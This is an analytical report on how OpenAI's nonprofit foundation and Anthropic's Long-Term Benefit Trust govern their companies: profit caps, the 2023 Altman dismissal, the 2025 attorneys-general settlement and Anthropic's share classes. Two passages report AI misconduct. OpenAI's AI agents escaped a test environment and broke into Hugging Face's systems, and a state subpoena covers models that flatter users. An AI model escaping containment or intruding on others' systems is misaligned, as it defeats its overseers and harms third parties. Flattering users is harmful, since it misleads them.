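Critics thought the nonprofit was being robbed, and one called the original plan "the theft of at least the millennium". In the 2024 interview, Wiblin and Chan Loui discussed a figure then circulating of $37.5 billion in shares, and Wiblin mentioned $80 billion as perhaps fairer. OpenAI was worth about $157 billion at the time, so those sums were about 24% and 51% of the company. The nonprofit's final 26% stake was close to the lower figure, and most of the increase in dollars came from OpenAI's rising value.

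But the 2024 plan would also have bought out the nonprofit's control. Chan Loui thought no sum could make up for that, because the charity existed to guide AGI, not to earn money. The final deal gave the Foundation about the same share of the company and let it keep the right to appoint the company's directors, which makes it considerably better than the plan critics first attacked.

The banks' estimates are a poor guide to fairness. GeekWire reported that Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, valued the company at $353 billion, while Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, valued it at $122 billion to $177 billion. Microsoft had a reason to prefer a low valuation because its old claim was capped at $92 billion, which is 26% of $353 billion but 52% of $177 billion. The nonprofit had a reason to prefer a high one, since it owned what was left after everyone else had been paid. Chan Loui said in 2024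 that the nonprofit had its own lawyers, but she knew of no valuation made on its behalf.

Nadella conceded in court that Microsoft now owned more of the company than the nonprofit did, and said this was because Microsoft had taken the risk. The investment could easily have been worth nothing. But Microsoft had agreed to the terms for taking that risk in 2019, 2021 and 2023, and those terms included the profit caps.

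### Did investors reject the cap or its cost?

The removal of the profit cap looks like the best evidence that commercial investors refuse terms that safety-motivated funders would accept. Investors with $26.6 billion at stake wrote conditions into their contracts, with a deadline. A donor who wanted AGI's profits to go to the public would have had no reason to ask for the cap's removal.

Yet commercial investors had helped create the capped company. Khosla Ventures joined the first round and Microsoft followed within months. By 2023 many other outside investors had also accepted caps, under which they could receive up to $169 billion in total. On this evidence, OpenAI didn't need safety-motivated investors to adopt a cap, and no public document shows that any of them asked for one.

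Both accounts can be true, because the cap had become far more expensive for investors. In 2019 they were like the doubter in the first table and tolerated the cap, which was unlikely to matter. By 2024 investors were more like the believer, and they objected as the cap began to matter. This is discouraging for a safety-motivated funder, since the cap was supposed to matter only if OpenAI became immensely valuable.

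However, it is easy to exaggerate the investors' power over OpenAI. OpenAI's valuation more than tripled in the year after October 2024, so the company could probably have insisted on terms that investors disliked, but its managers may not have wanted to. The 2019 structure capped employees' returns too, and Altman argued publicly for ordinary shares. A deadline set by investors would have helped any manager who wanted to persuade the nonprofit's board that it had no choice. The reported contracts show that the two sides agreed to the condition, but not which side suggested it first.

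The board had an honest argument for giving way. Its mission was to build AGI safely, and as Chan Loui pointed out, it could say it had no hope of doing so without more capital. Safety-motivated funders could not offer an alternative. The $100 million that Karnofsky had reportedly discussed in 2017 to keep OpenAI a nonprofit was less than 0.4% of the sum investors could now claw back.

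## Nonprofit control in use: the 2023 dismissal and the 2025 settlement

OpenAI's nonprofit board could agree to drop the profit cap because it still controlled the company. It had openly used that control against management only once, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Tuesday night it had agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving.

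### Four votes out of six

The board had six members that November. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The outside members were Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Removing Altman took four votes, so the outside members needed one of the insiders, and Sutskever joined them.

Each of the four votes was therefore decisive. Toner, whom Karnofsky may have picked as his successor, cast the kind of vote that Karnofsky thought could justify a board seat.

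The board did not legally need a shareholder vote or investors' permission, because the nonprofit managed the business through a company it owned. Microsoft had committed $13 billion but had no board seat or vote, and it learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. OpenAI had also warned investors in their agreements that its mission came before their returns. Some investors considered suing, but they would have struggled to show that the directors had broken a duty to them.

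The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events for OpenAI's new directors. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct had not required it to do so.

### The five days

In its announcement on Friday, the board accused Altman of not being "consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples then or in the next few days. It made Mira Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair, and Brockman resigned within hours.

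Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. The board refused, and late on Sunday it appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as the new interim chief executive. A few hours later Satya Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research team at Microsoft.

On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter to the board. They threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. They said Microsoft had promised jobs for all of them. Sutskever signed too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

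The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday night. Altman came back as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board, as did Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who became chair. Altman regained a seat on the board in March 2024.

### Toner's reasons

Toner gave a fuller explanation in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that over several years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright.

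The best-known example is that the board got no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter. Toner also complained that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She said Altman had on several occasions given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had. She also accused him of lying to other directors to try to push her off the board after her brief on costly signals appeared.

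The ChatGPT story is less damning than it sounds. OpenAI's managers considered the release a minor research preview, and some of the company's own safety staff didn't know about it. In a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, the highest guess was reportedly 100,000. Taylor and Summers pointed out in The Economist that the underlying model had already been available for more than eight months.

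OpenAI also said that it had put the fund in Altman's name because that was the quickest way to set it up, and that he had no personal investment in it. He gave up ownership in 2024. Whether he had a financial interest mattered because a majority of the nonprofit's directors could not have a financial stake in the company.

The complaint about safety processes is the most serious one for anyone who hoped the board would make OpenAI safer, because directors who don't know how well a lab's checks work can't tell when to intervene, whatever their legal powers. But it also has the least public detail behind it.

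Taylor and Summers rejected Toner's account. They wrote that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances.

This conclusion fits Toner's 2023 statement that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company. Neither side says the board tried to stop a dangerous model. The dismissal is therefore a good test of whether the nonprofit could control OpenAI at all, but it is weak evidence of how the nonprofit would have used that control.

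### Why the board lost

The people with the legal power to decide who ran OpenAI were not the people who could keep it running.

| | Power in law | Power in practice |
|---|---|---|
| The four directors | Could dismiss Altman and choose a successor | Could not make anyone work for the successor |
| Altman | One vote out of six | Most staff and investors wanted him back |
| Staff | None | Could leave together |
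| Microsoft | None over the dismissal | Could hire the staff and already had a licence to the technology |
| Other investors | None over the dismissal | Could refuse to put in more money |

Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat much more credible. Any rival could have hired a few dozen researchers, but they would have had to start again without OpenAI's models. Microsoft already had a licence to those models and owned the computers OpenAI used, so the lab could have moved there almost whole. The licence, which OpenAI had granted to raise money, had also weakened the nonprofit's control, because the nonprofit no longer had anything Microsoft needed.

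Staff had money at stake as well. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have ended the sale.

Still, the directors' legal power won them concessions. Nobody could remove the directors, so Altman's supporters had to negotiate. The directors kept D'Angelo on the board, kept Altman and Brockman off it for the time being, and got an independent investigation.

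The board might have done better with more preparation. It could have started with an investigation, asked Altman for written answers and set conditions for his staying on. If he had then broken them, it would have had a case to put to staff on the Friday. Toner has said the board kept the plan secret because it expected Altman to do everything he could to block it. That fear was reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the board was still giving no examples by Monday, when nearly the whole company was choosing sides.

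Toner and McCauley also lost their seats as a result of using the power. They had been the two directors with the closest ties to people who worry about AI catastrophe. OpenAI did not have another director who specialised in AI safety until August 2024, when Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the board.

### The attorneys general step in

The nonprofit's new directors were much less likely to oppose management. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would "run and control" all operations. The nonprofit would hire staff for charitable projects in health care, education and science. It would own shares in the company but have no more say over it than any other minority shareholder.

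Investors wanted the change, and the directors who could have blocked it supported it. In an ordinary company, that would have been enough for it to go ahead. But a charity has no owners to hold it to its purpose, so state attorneys general do that. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its assets in California, so the attorneys general of both states had a say.

OpenAI's founders made it a charity to show that the technology would belong to the world, and partly to attract recruits. Nothing suggests that any of them wanted a state official to supervise them, but that supervision turned out to be the most durable part of the nonprofit form because it didn't depend on who sat on the board.

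It did depend on the attorneys general wanting to act, and campaigners worked hard to persuade them. On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its plans. By then, OpenAI had announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

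Tyler Whitmer thought this concession might mean very little. In the 80,000 Hours interview that May, he and Rob Wiblin considered what would happen if the nonprofit's only power were to elect the PBC's directors. It could replace any who cared too much about profit, but their replacements would have the same duty to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. The attorneys general, whose authority was over the charity, would lose most of their influence over the business.

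Outsiders also could not easily tell exactly what the public stood to lose, because the agreement that set out the nonprofit's powers over the business was secret. They knew only what OpenAI had chosen to describe on its website.

### What OpenAI agreed to

The attorneys general did not go to court. In late October 2025 they agreed not to object to the restructuring, in return for a set of conditions. The fullest version is the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The main conditions are these:

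- The OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The company and the Foundation have the same mission. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only that mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the Foundation's board. It has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, which the company must guarantee in a contract.
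- The SSC can require precautions, up to halting the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The SSC's chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings. Within a year, a second director also had to serve on the Foundation's board alone.
- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create new shares that vote on directors.
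- The company must give the Foundation the staff, research and models it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation decides.
- The company must report publicly on its mission every year, and its executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

The conditions answer Whitmer's main objections from May, at least on safety. They also give the attorneys general specific promises to enforce. A court in San Francisco would hear any dispute over the California agreement, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's consent.

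Some of the protections are weaker than they look. The Foundation's powers over the company come from a special class of shares, which the Foundation's board may give up. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or a change to the company's mission, but the agreement gives the attorney general no veto, so one who objected would have to find grounds to sue.

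The company's charter also lets other shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. When the Foundation held its original 26% stake, this would have required about 90% of the other shareholders' votes, which they could not have reached without Microsoft. Later share sales have reduced the Foundation's stake to about 22.5%, so the other shareholders would now need about 86% of their combined votes. Even if they removed directors, the Foundation would appoint the replacements.

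The attorneys general were concerned with more than safety. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta counted OpenAI's promise to stay in California among the concessions he had won. The memorandum lists that promise first, before anything about control of the company.

### The case that this was a rescue

In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Whitmer and three other campaigners assessed the outcome against the structure OpenAI had used since 2019 and the December 2024 plan.

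| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Manages it directly | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
| Attorneys general's oversight of the business | Broad | Almost none | Narrower, with specific conditions |
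| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No, apart from safety decisions |
| Promise to stop competing with a safer project | Yes | Not by default | Yes, but not in the company's charter |

The settlement improves on the 2024 plan in almost every respect. The campaigners called it "a substantial improvement" and considered the approval right over safety decisions the most important gain. They also suggested that the attorneys general might supervise OpenAI more closely than before. The attorneys general already had broad power but no obligation to use it, whereas the settlement commits OpenAI to regular meetings and public reports.

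The settlement may also have made private lawsuits more practical. Whitmer argued in November 2025 that shareholders would have a better chance of winning a suit if the company's directors put profit ahead of safety, because the charter now explicitly forbids it.

None of this would have happened if OpenAI had been an ordinary PBC from the start. Its board and shareholders could have voted to change its purpose, and no attorney general would have had a charity to protect. OpenAI's early donors made the charity possible, and in that sense their money led to the settlement ten years later, though they hadn't planned it.

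### The case that it was a loss

Whitmer didn't think the settlement was good in absolute terms. He said that, compared with what OpenAI promised in 2015, the result is "in some sense a catastrophe".

Under the 2019 structure, the mission came first in everything OpenAI did. It now comes first only on questions of safety and security, and OpenAI has not published its definition of those terms. The campaigners regretted that the rule doesn't clearly cover lobbying, for example, where a company's commercial interests can easily conflict with its mission. The September 2024 board resolution that sets out the SSC's authority is also secret.

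The nonprofit also lost its exclusive claim to govern AGI, which the campaigners called "a poignant loss". OpenAI had created its commercial arm in 2019 to pay for building AGI that the nonprofit would control. The company can now sell AGI like any other product unless the SSC objects on safety grounds.

OpenAI retained the promise in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, to stop competing with and start helping any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to building AGI before it did. Delaware's officials considered the Charter one of the key concessions they obtained. But the company is required only to publish the Charter. The promise is not in the certificate of incorporation, which would have made it legally binding.

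The overlap between the two boards may be a bigger problem than any of these. When the restructuring closed, every director of the Foundation except Kolter was also a director of the company, so the Foundation directors' power to dismiss the company's directors was largely a power to dismiss themselves. Those who sit on both boards must put the mission first when acting for the Foundation and balance it against profit when acting for the company. The attorneys general responded by requiring annual training on the difference.

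If most of the directors are loyal to the company, the Foundation's exclusive right to appoint them mainly protects management from shareholders. That protection may have been part of the term's appeal to management, in which case agreeing to it was not much of a concession. The campaigners cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI was already considering special voting rights for the nonprofit in February 2025, when Elon Musk was trying to buy control, to fend off a takeover.

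The Foundation's wealth also gives it a reason to hesitate to halt a release. By September 2026 its stake was worth nearly $200 billion. If the SSC halted a major release and the company's value fell by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $10 billion on paper, compared with the $1 billion or more it planned to spend over a year. The campaigners also worried that promising the Foundation extra shares if the price rises tenfold would bias it towards speed.

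Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen went further, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit". The dismissal of November 2023 is an obvious counterexample, but not a reassuring one, because the directors who tried it lost their seats, which could deter other directors from halting a release.

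Halting one release is a much smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive, so the SSC's power is probably easier to use than the broader power the board used in 2023. Staff might complain about a delay, but few would resign over it, and Altman's allies would not need to choose between him and the board. Kolter has testified that the committee formally asked for delays twice.

### A donor tries to enforce the mission

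While the attorneys general were negotiating, Musk was suing as a donor to hold OpenAI to its mission. He asked for damages, Altman's removal from the board, and an end to the for-profit structure. The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026.

On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI had argued that it never promised to remain a nonprofit forever. The jurors didn't have to decide whether that was true, because they answered only the verdict form's questions about timing (The Decoder, 2026).

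Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal is unlikely to succeed. In Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, law professor Shubha Ghosh said such findings can rarely be appealed because the rule on time limits is usually clear.

The case therefore leaves open whether a donor can force an AI lab to remain a charity, but it does show that a donor who waits several years to see whether a lab keeps its word may be too late to sue. OpenAI created its for-profit company in 2019, and Musk sued in 2024. The attorneys general acted before the restructuring closed, while OpenAI still needed them to accept its plan, so they could negotiate over it.

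### Who guards the settlement

The settlement's success depends partly on a few part-time directors. In September 2026 Whitmer and other campaigners checked the public evidence on 20 of its conditions. They rated OpenAI plainly compliant with five, presumed it compliant with eight more, mostly for lack of evidence to the contrary, and thought it might be breaking three (Not For Private Gain, 2026). The easiest conditions to confirm included keeping the headquarters in California and publishing the Charter. The most important condition requires directors to ignore shareholders' interests when they discuss safety, and nobody outside OpenAI can easily check whether they do.

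The campaigners found no public evidence that the SSC had any staff of its own to oversee the company, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants. The Foundation had no chief executive. When a lawyer at the Musk trial asked Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he described it as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That is an odd description of an arrangement in which the nonprofit has the final say on safety, even though he was answering a question about research and the nonprofit was never supposed to run its own laboratory.

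OpenAI had added two directors in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both run companies that are substantial OpenAI customers. Because they joined both boards, the Foundation still had only one director who served on its board alone, and it had promised to have two by late October.

Paul Christiano filled the gap on 9 September. Since leaving OpenAI's staff, he had founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and was advising the US government's centre for testing AI models. He kept that job and will recuse himself there from matters involving OpenAI. In the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he called alignment "a difficult technical problem" and said the SSC's responsibility had become "more important and more challenging than ever".

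Christiano is about as independent and well qualified a choice as critics could have asked for. But *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, pointed out that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors, Christiano and Kolter, now serve only on its board. They would need four more votes for a majority. They are better placed on the SSC, which had four members in November 2025. If only Christiano has joined since then and nobody has left, they hold two of its five seats and need only one more vote.

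The timing suggests OpenAI was under pressure. In July it had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Christiano joined seven weeks later. The settlement required OpenAI to appoint someone, but not necessarily an expert on AI risk. The incident probably made appointing a banker or another customer harder to justify.

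### The states' inquiries and the delayed listing

Bonta promised in 2025 to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI, and several official inquiries have begun since, though most have little to do with the settlement. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general began investigating the company over user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). The subpoena covered subjects such as advertising, health data and models that flatter their users (Goddard, 2026, *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*).

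California's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident, which *OpenAI Report Card* also described, comes closer. OpenAI's staff had to decide how to contain the agents, how closely to watch them, and when to resume testing after the first signs of trouble. If those count as safety and security decisions, the company had to make them with only the mission in mind, and the SSC had the right to review them. The state has not said it is investigating a breach of the settlement, but if it finds that OpenAI took risks to save time or money, it can enforce the existing agreement.

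OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public will test the settlement in another way. On 8 June 2026, the company filed confidential paperwork for a listing. The restructuring and the victory over Musk had cleared the way, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year, calling it an "ill-advised moment" and saying that OpenAI had a lot to do on safety and alignment, according to Ma's *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026). The listing is now more likely in 2027.

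The campaigners want OpenAI to confirm before then that the Foundation's special shares and the SSC's contract will survive the listing. New public shareholders will probably care more about returns than about the mission, and further share sales will shrink the Foundation's stake.

A listing could also make the mission easier to enforce. While OpenAI is private, the 2% stake needed to sue over its public purpose would cost about $17 billion at its $852 billion valuation. After a listing, $2 million worth of shares would be enough, so a safety-motivated funder who couldn't afford another seat on OpenAI's board could still afford to sue its directors.

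## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, from its design to the stock market

OpenAI's safeguard depends on a charity whose directors mostly sit on the company's board as well. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group of people with no financial stake in the company, chooses most of the directors. Anthropic also went public before OpenAI, pricing its shares at $83 on 18 November and starting trading the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The listing made the trust's powers easier to examine, but it also changed who can overrule the trust.

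### The design of 2023

Anthropic's argument for the trust began with the risk to people who have no dealings with the company. Customers and suppliers can bargain with it or go elsewhere, but a stranger harmed by a dangerous model can do neither. Anthropic concluded that becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC) would let directors consider other people's interests but give them little incentive to do so. It therefore set out to create "a different kind of stockholder".

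The trust has five trustees, who serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees choose their own successors. They must consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments, according to Anthropic's lawyers, Morley and colleagues. The trustees can ask the company for any information they reasonably need, though it can refuse, for example to protect customers' secrets.

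The trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three. The power to elect a third was due in May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first, and it took effect in November 2024. When Anthropic created the trust's shares, it also created a board seat for investors in its Series C and later rounds, so the commercial investors who accepted the trust were also represented on the board.

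Anthropic wanted the trustees to focus on rare, extreme events and to make sure its leaders had good reason to check future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to release them. It did not expect the trustees to interfere in ordinary business.

The trustees have indirect power over company decisions. They get advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but depend on the directors they chose to vote against those actions. A Wall Street Journal report, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), made this power sound more direct than it is by describing the trust as able to stop company decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic told investors the trustees have no authority over daily management or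 strategy.

### Could shareholders remove the trust?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who had argued that the trust might be powerless, obtained Anthropic's charter from the State of Delaware in 2024. Stein-Perlman (2024) explained in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that shareholders could approve a change to the trust's rights either by a single vote of all the voting shares or by separate votes of three groups.

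| Votes needed | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Single vote:** all voting shares | 75% | 85% |
| **Separate votes:** founders' common stock | Majority | 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | Majority | 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |

However shareholders voted, the change also needed the agreement of at least 75% of the board, which meant four directors on a board of five. Once the trust had elected three of the five, at least two of those three would have had to support the change.

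The reported 85% threshold for removing the trust is therefore correct but incomplete. It applied only from November 2025, shareholders could avoid it by voting in separate groups, and they needed the board's agreement either way. The count also excluded non-voting stock. Amazon and Google could not have removed the trust together, though Stein-Perlman had originally feared they could.

The separate votes gave the Series A investors, who included Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a say of their own. This is some of the best evidence that safety-motivated funders got a formal role in protecting a safeguard. The role was limited, because a big enough majority in a single vote could bypass them. The charter doesn't show whether they had asked for the role, and they appear to have lost it when Anthropic listed, since none of its five current share classes is reserved for them.

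By October 2026 the 85% rule was no longer in the charter. Finding nothing there that let shareholders override the trust, loops inferred that any such power must be in the trust agreement, a separate document. Morley and colleagues had written that the charter and the trust agreement used the same procedures for major changes, so the agreement may have contained the 85% rule too. But this is a guess about the rules just before the listing, and the figure may not apply to the listed company.

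Morley and colleagues defended the override as a sensible precaution, since the trust's design was untested and nobody could be sure it would work. The required majority rose as Anthropic gained experience and its technology became more powerful. This is a good argument for having some override, but a weaker one for keeping the details private.

### The unpublished agreement

Stein-Perlman suspected that most of the shareholders' power over the trust came from the trust agreement, and thought the company and its long-standing shareholders might easily undermine the trustees by using their right to enforce the agreement.

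The worry is probably exaggerated, because enforcing the trust's rules is different from overruling a decision that the rules allow. Still, the trustees must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the mission, and a shareholder could accuse them of getting the balance wrong.

The agreement was still unpublished in early October 2026, as was a voting agreement that loops warned might restrict how the trust chooses directors. Zinner reported from the prospectus that the trustees appoint new members by majority vote and can serve any number of terms, but must first notify the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board.

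Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the committee that helps choose directors. Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to have an independent committee for this, but it exempts companies with a controlling shareholder. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board, as Reuters explained in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The trust was meant to keep some distance between management and the board, but its power to elect directors has allowed a manager to join this committee.

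### The empty seats

The trust was slow to use its power. It was due to choose its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice, the technology executive Jay Kreps, until May 2024. The trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board in November 2024 but did not fill enough seats until April 2026, by which time the board had grown to seven. Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, became the trust's fourth director, alongside Kreps, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and the former White House official Chris Liddell.

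Kreps resigned on 22 May. If loops is right about who appointed whom, the trust's directors had held an actual majority for about five weeks.

The seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The delay may have an innocent explanation, because it is hard to find people who understand the industry and have no competing interests, and loops presumed that Kreps had left because of a conflict. But the trust's right to elect a majority is of little use while the seat is empty.

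### From alignment research to central banking

The trust has had vacancies of its own, and only one of the founding trustees remains.

| Trustee | Best known for | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah | Running a global health charity | Chair since 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | Leading RAND, a policy research institute | Left in December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Research on AI alignment | Left in April 2024 |
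| Kanika Bahl | Running a global development charity | Left |
| Zach Robinson | Running an effective altruism organisation | Left |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and public policy | Joined as Bahl and Robinson left; no longer a trustee |
| Richard Fontaine | National security policy | Trustee |
| Ben Bernanke | Chairing the Federal Reserve | Joined in June 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physics; advising the government on security | Joined in October 2026 |

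Kahn (2026) reported the latest appointment in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, five days before Anthropic published its plans to list its shares. The trust's fifth seat was still vacant when the company issued its final prospectus.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". He is right about its current members, but the trust has changed less than it first appears. Christiano was the only alignment researcher among the original five, and three of the others ran charities. When he left, the trust lost the one member who could have judged Anthropic's technical safety work for himself. He now helps to oversee safety at OpenAI.

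Anthropic has defended appointing trustees with broader backgrounds. When Cuéllar joined, it quoted Daniela Amodei praising his ability to work across law, government, academia and technology. It also pointed to Bernanke's experience leading the central bank through the 2008 financial crisis. That experience could be very useful because trustees choose directors and decide whether to keep them, and someone who has run a public institution in a crisis may be less likely to give way to a popular chief executive.

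But the trustees also have to notice when the board is ignoring a danger. If a model's test results look worrying, a former central banker will probably need someone to explain them, and the easiest people to ask are the company's own staff. Even one trustee with a background in alignment would help the others know which questions to ask.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, set out the structure the company would have after listing. The final prospectus kept the same five classes of shares.

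| Class | Holders | Share of profits? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
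| T | The trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |

The founders therefore control the other three seats but have no say over the trust's four. However, one of the four requires an additional approval, according to Zinner.

The founders vote their share as a group, and a majority of them must agree, so Dario Amodei can't control the vote alone. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic has also called a co-founder, is not part of the group (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). The founders keep their 50.1% share when Anthropic sells more stock. They also keep it when they give away their own stock, which matters because each of them has pledged to donate 80% of it.

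### If the trust's directors want a new chief executive

In the week of the listing, three years after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who at Anthropic could say no when its mission and commercial interests collide. That question would arise if the trust's directors thought Dario Amodei was taking reckless risks and wanted to dismiss him.

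The trust's four directors can win a board vote if all four seats are filled and all four agree. The board appoints the chief executive, so the founders' shares give them no vote on that appointment. The founders also can't remove the trust's directors. If one of the four hesitates, the trustees can replace that director and the board can vote again.

With only three directors, as in October 2026, the trust would be much weaker. If the other three opposed the dismissal, the vote would be tied and Amodei would keep the job, unless his conflict of interest kept him out of the vote. The trustees would first need to fill the empty seat. If that seat is the one that needs an additional approval, whoever gives the approval could delay the appointment just when the trustees needed it.

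This is still a stronger legal position than the outside directors had at OpenAI in 2023. They needed the support of an insider, Ilya Sutskever, to fire Sam Altman, and he changed sides three days later. Anthropic's trustees don't need an insider, and if a director they had appointed gave in to pressure, they could appoint someone else.

They would face the same practical problem, though. Anthropic's staff could threaten to leave with Amodei, and several large companies would be eager to hire them. Anthropic's staff also have a vote, which OpenAI's staff lacked.

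### If the founders and staff want to change the trust

Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, founders who had lost the argument over the chief executive could change the trust with the support of enough employees.

They probably could not do this through an ordinary charter amendment, because that would need a board resolution, and the trust's directors can have a majority on the board. The power to overrule the trust must therefore work in some other way, perhaps through terms the trustees have already accepted in the trust agreement.

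The employees' vote is a check on the founders, who can't change the trust by themselves, but its strength depends on what the staff think. About nine in ten of OpenAI's employees signed the letter supporting Altman. If Anthropic's staff were as loyal to Amodei, they might vote to overturn the trust's victory. But if they thought the founders were being reckless, they could protect the trust by refusing to support a change.

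Trustees considering a dismissal would therefore need to prepare a case for the staff as well as the board. OpenAI's directors gave employees no examples of Altman's alleged dishonesty, and if Anthropic's trustees made the same mistake, the trust could also lose its legal powers.

Employees seem to have taken over a role that investors had under the 2024 charter. For a safety-motivated funder, this is probably better than giving the role to public shareholders. Many of Anthropic's staff joined because of its reputation for safety, whereas most people who buy its stock only want its price to rise. But the founders are the employees' bosses, and had no such power over Tallinn or Moskovitz. Employees may also own stock that would fall in value if the trust won.

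### If public shareholders want faster profits

The public bought 1.127 billion shares in Anthropic's offering (Anthropic, 2026). Suppose these investors and all other Class A shareholders want the company to release its models sooner and spend less on testing them.

Class A holders lose even if they all vote the same way, because together they have only 49.9% of the votes. Lichtenberg quoted Anthropic's warning that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. They can sell their shares or sue the directors, but Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation would help the directors in court.

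The shareholders' best chance would come from a split among the founders. If a majority of the founders can't agree, their share's votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so a rebel board candidate with 60% of the Class A votes would get 60% of the total. Even if rebels won all three seats, the trust could still outvote them with its four.

Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, bought shares in a $26 billion private sale alongside the listing, and these shares carry no general vote either. Some of these companies have a different kind of influence because they supply Anthropic with computing power. Zinner described contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent, but cautioned that their existence is not evidence that a supplier has used them to pressure the company.

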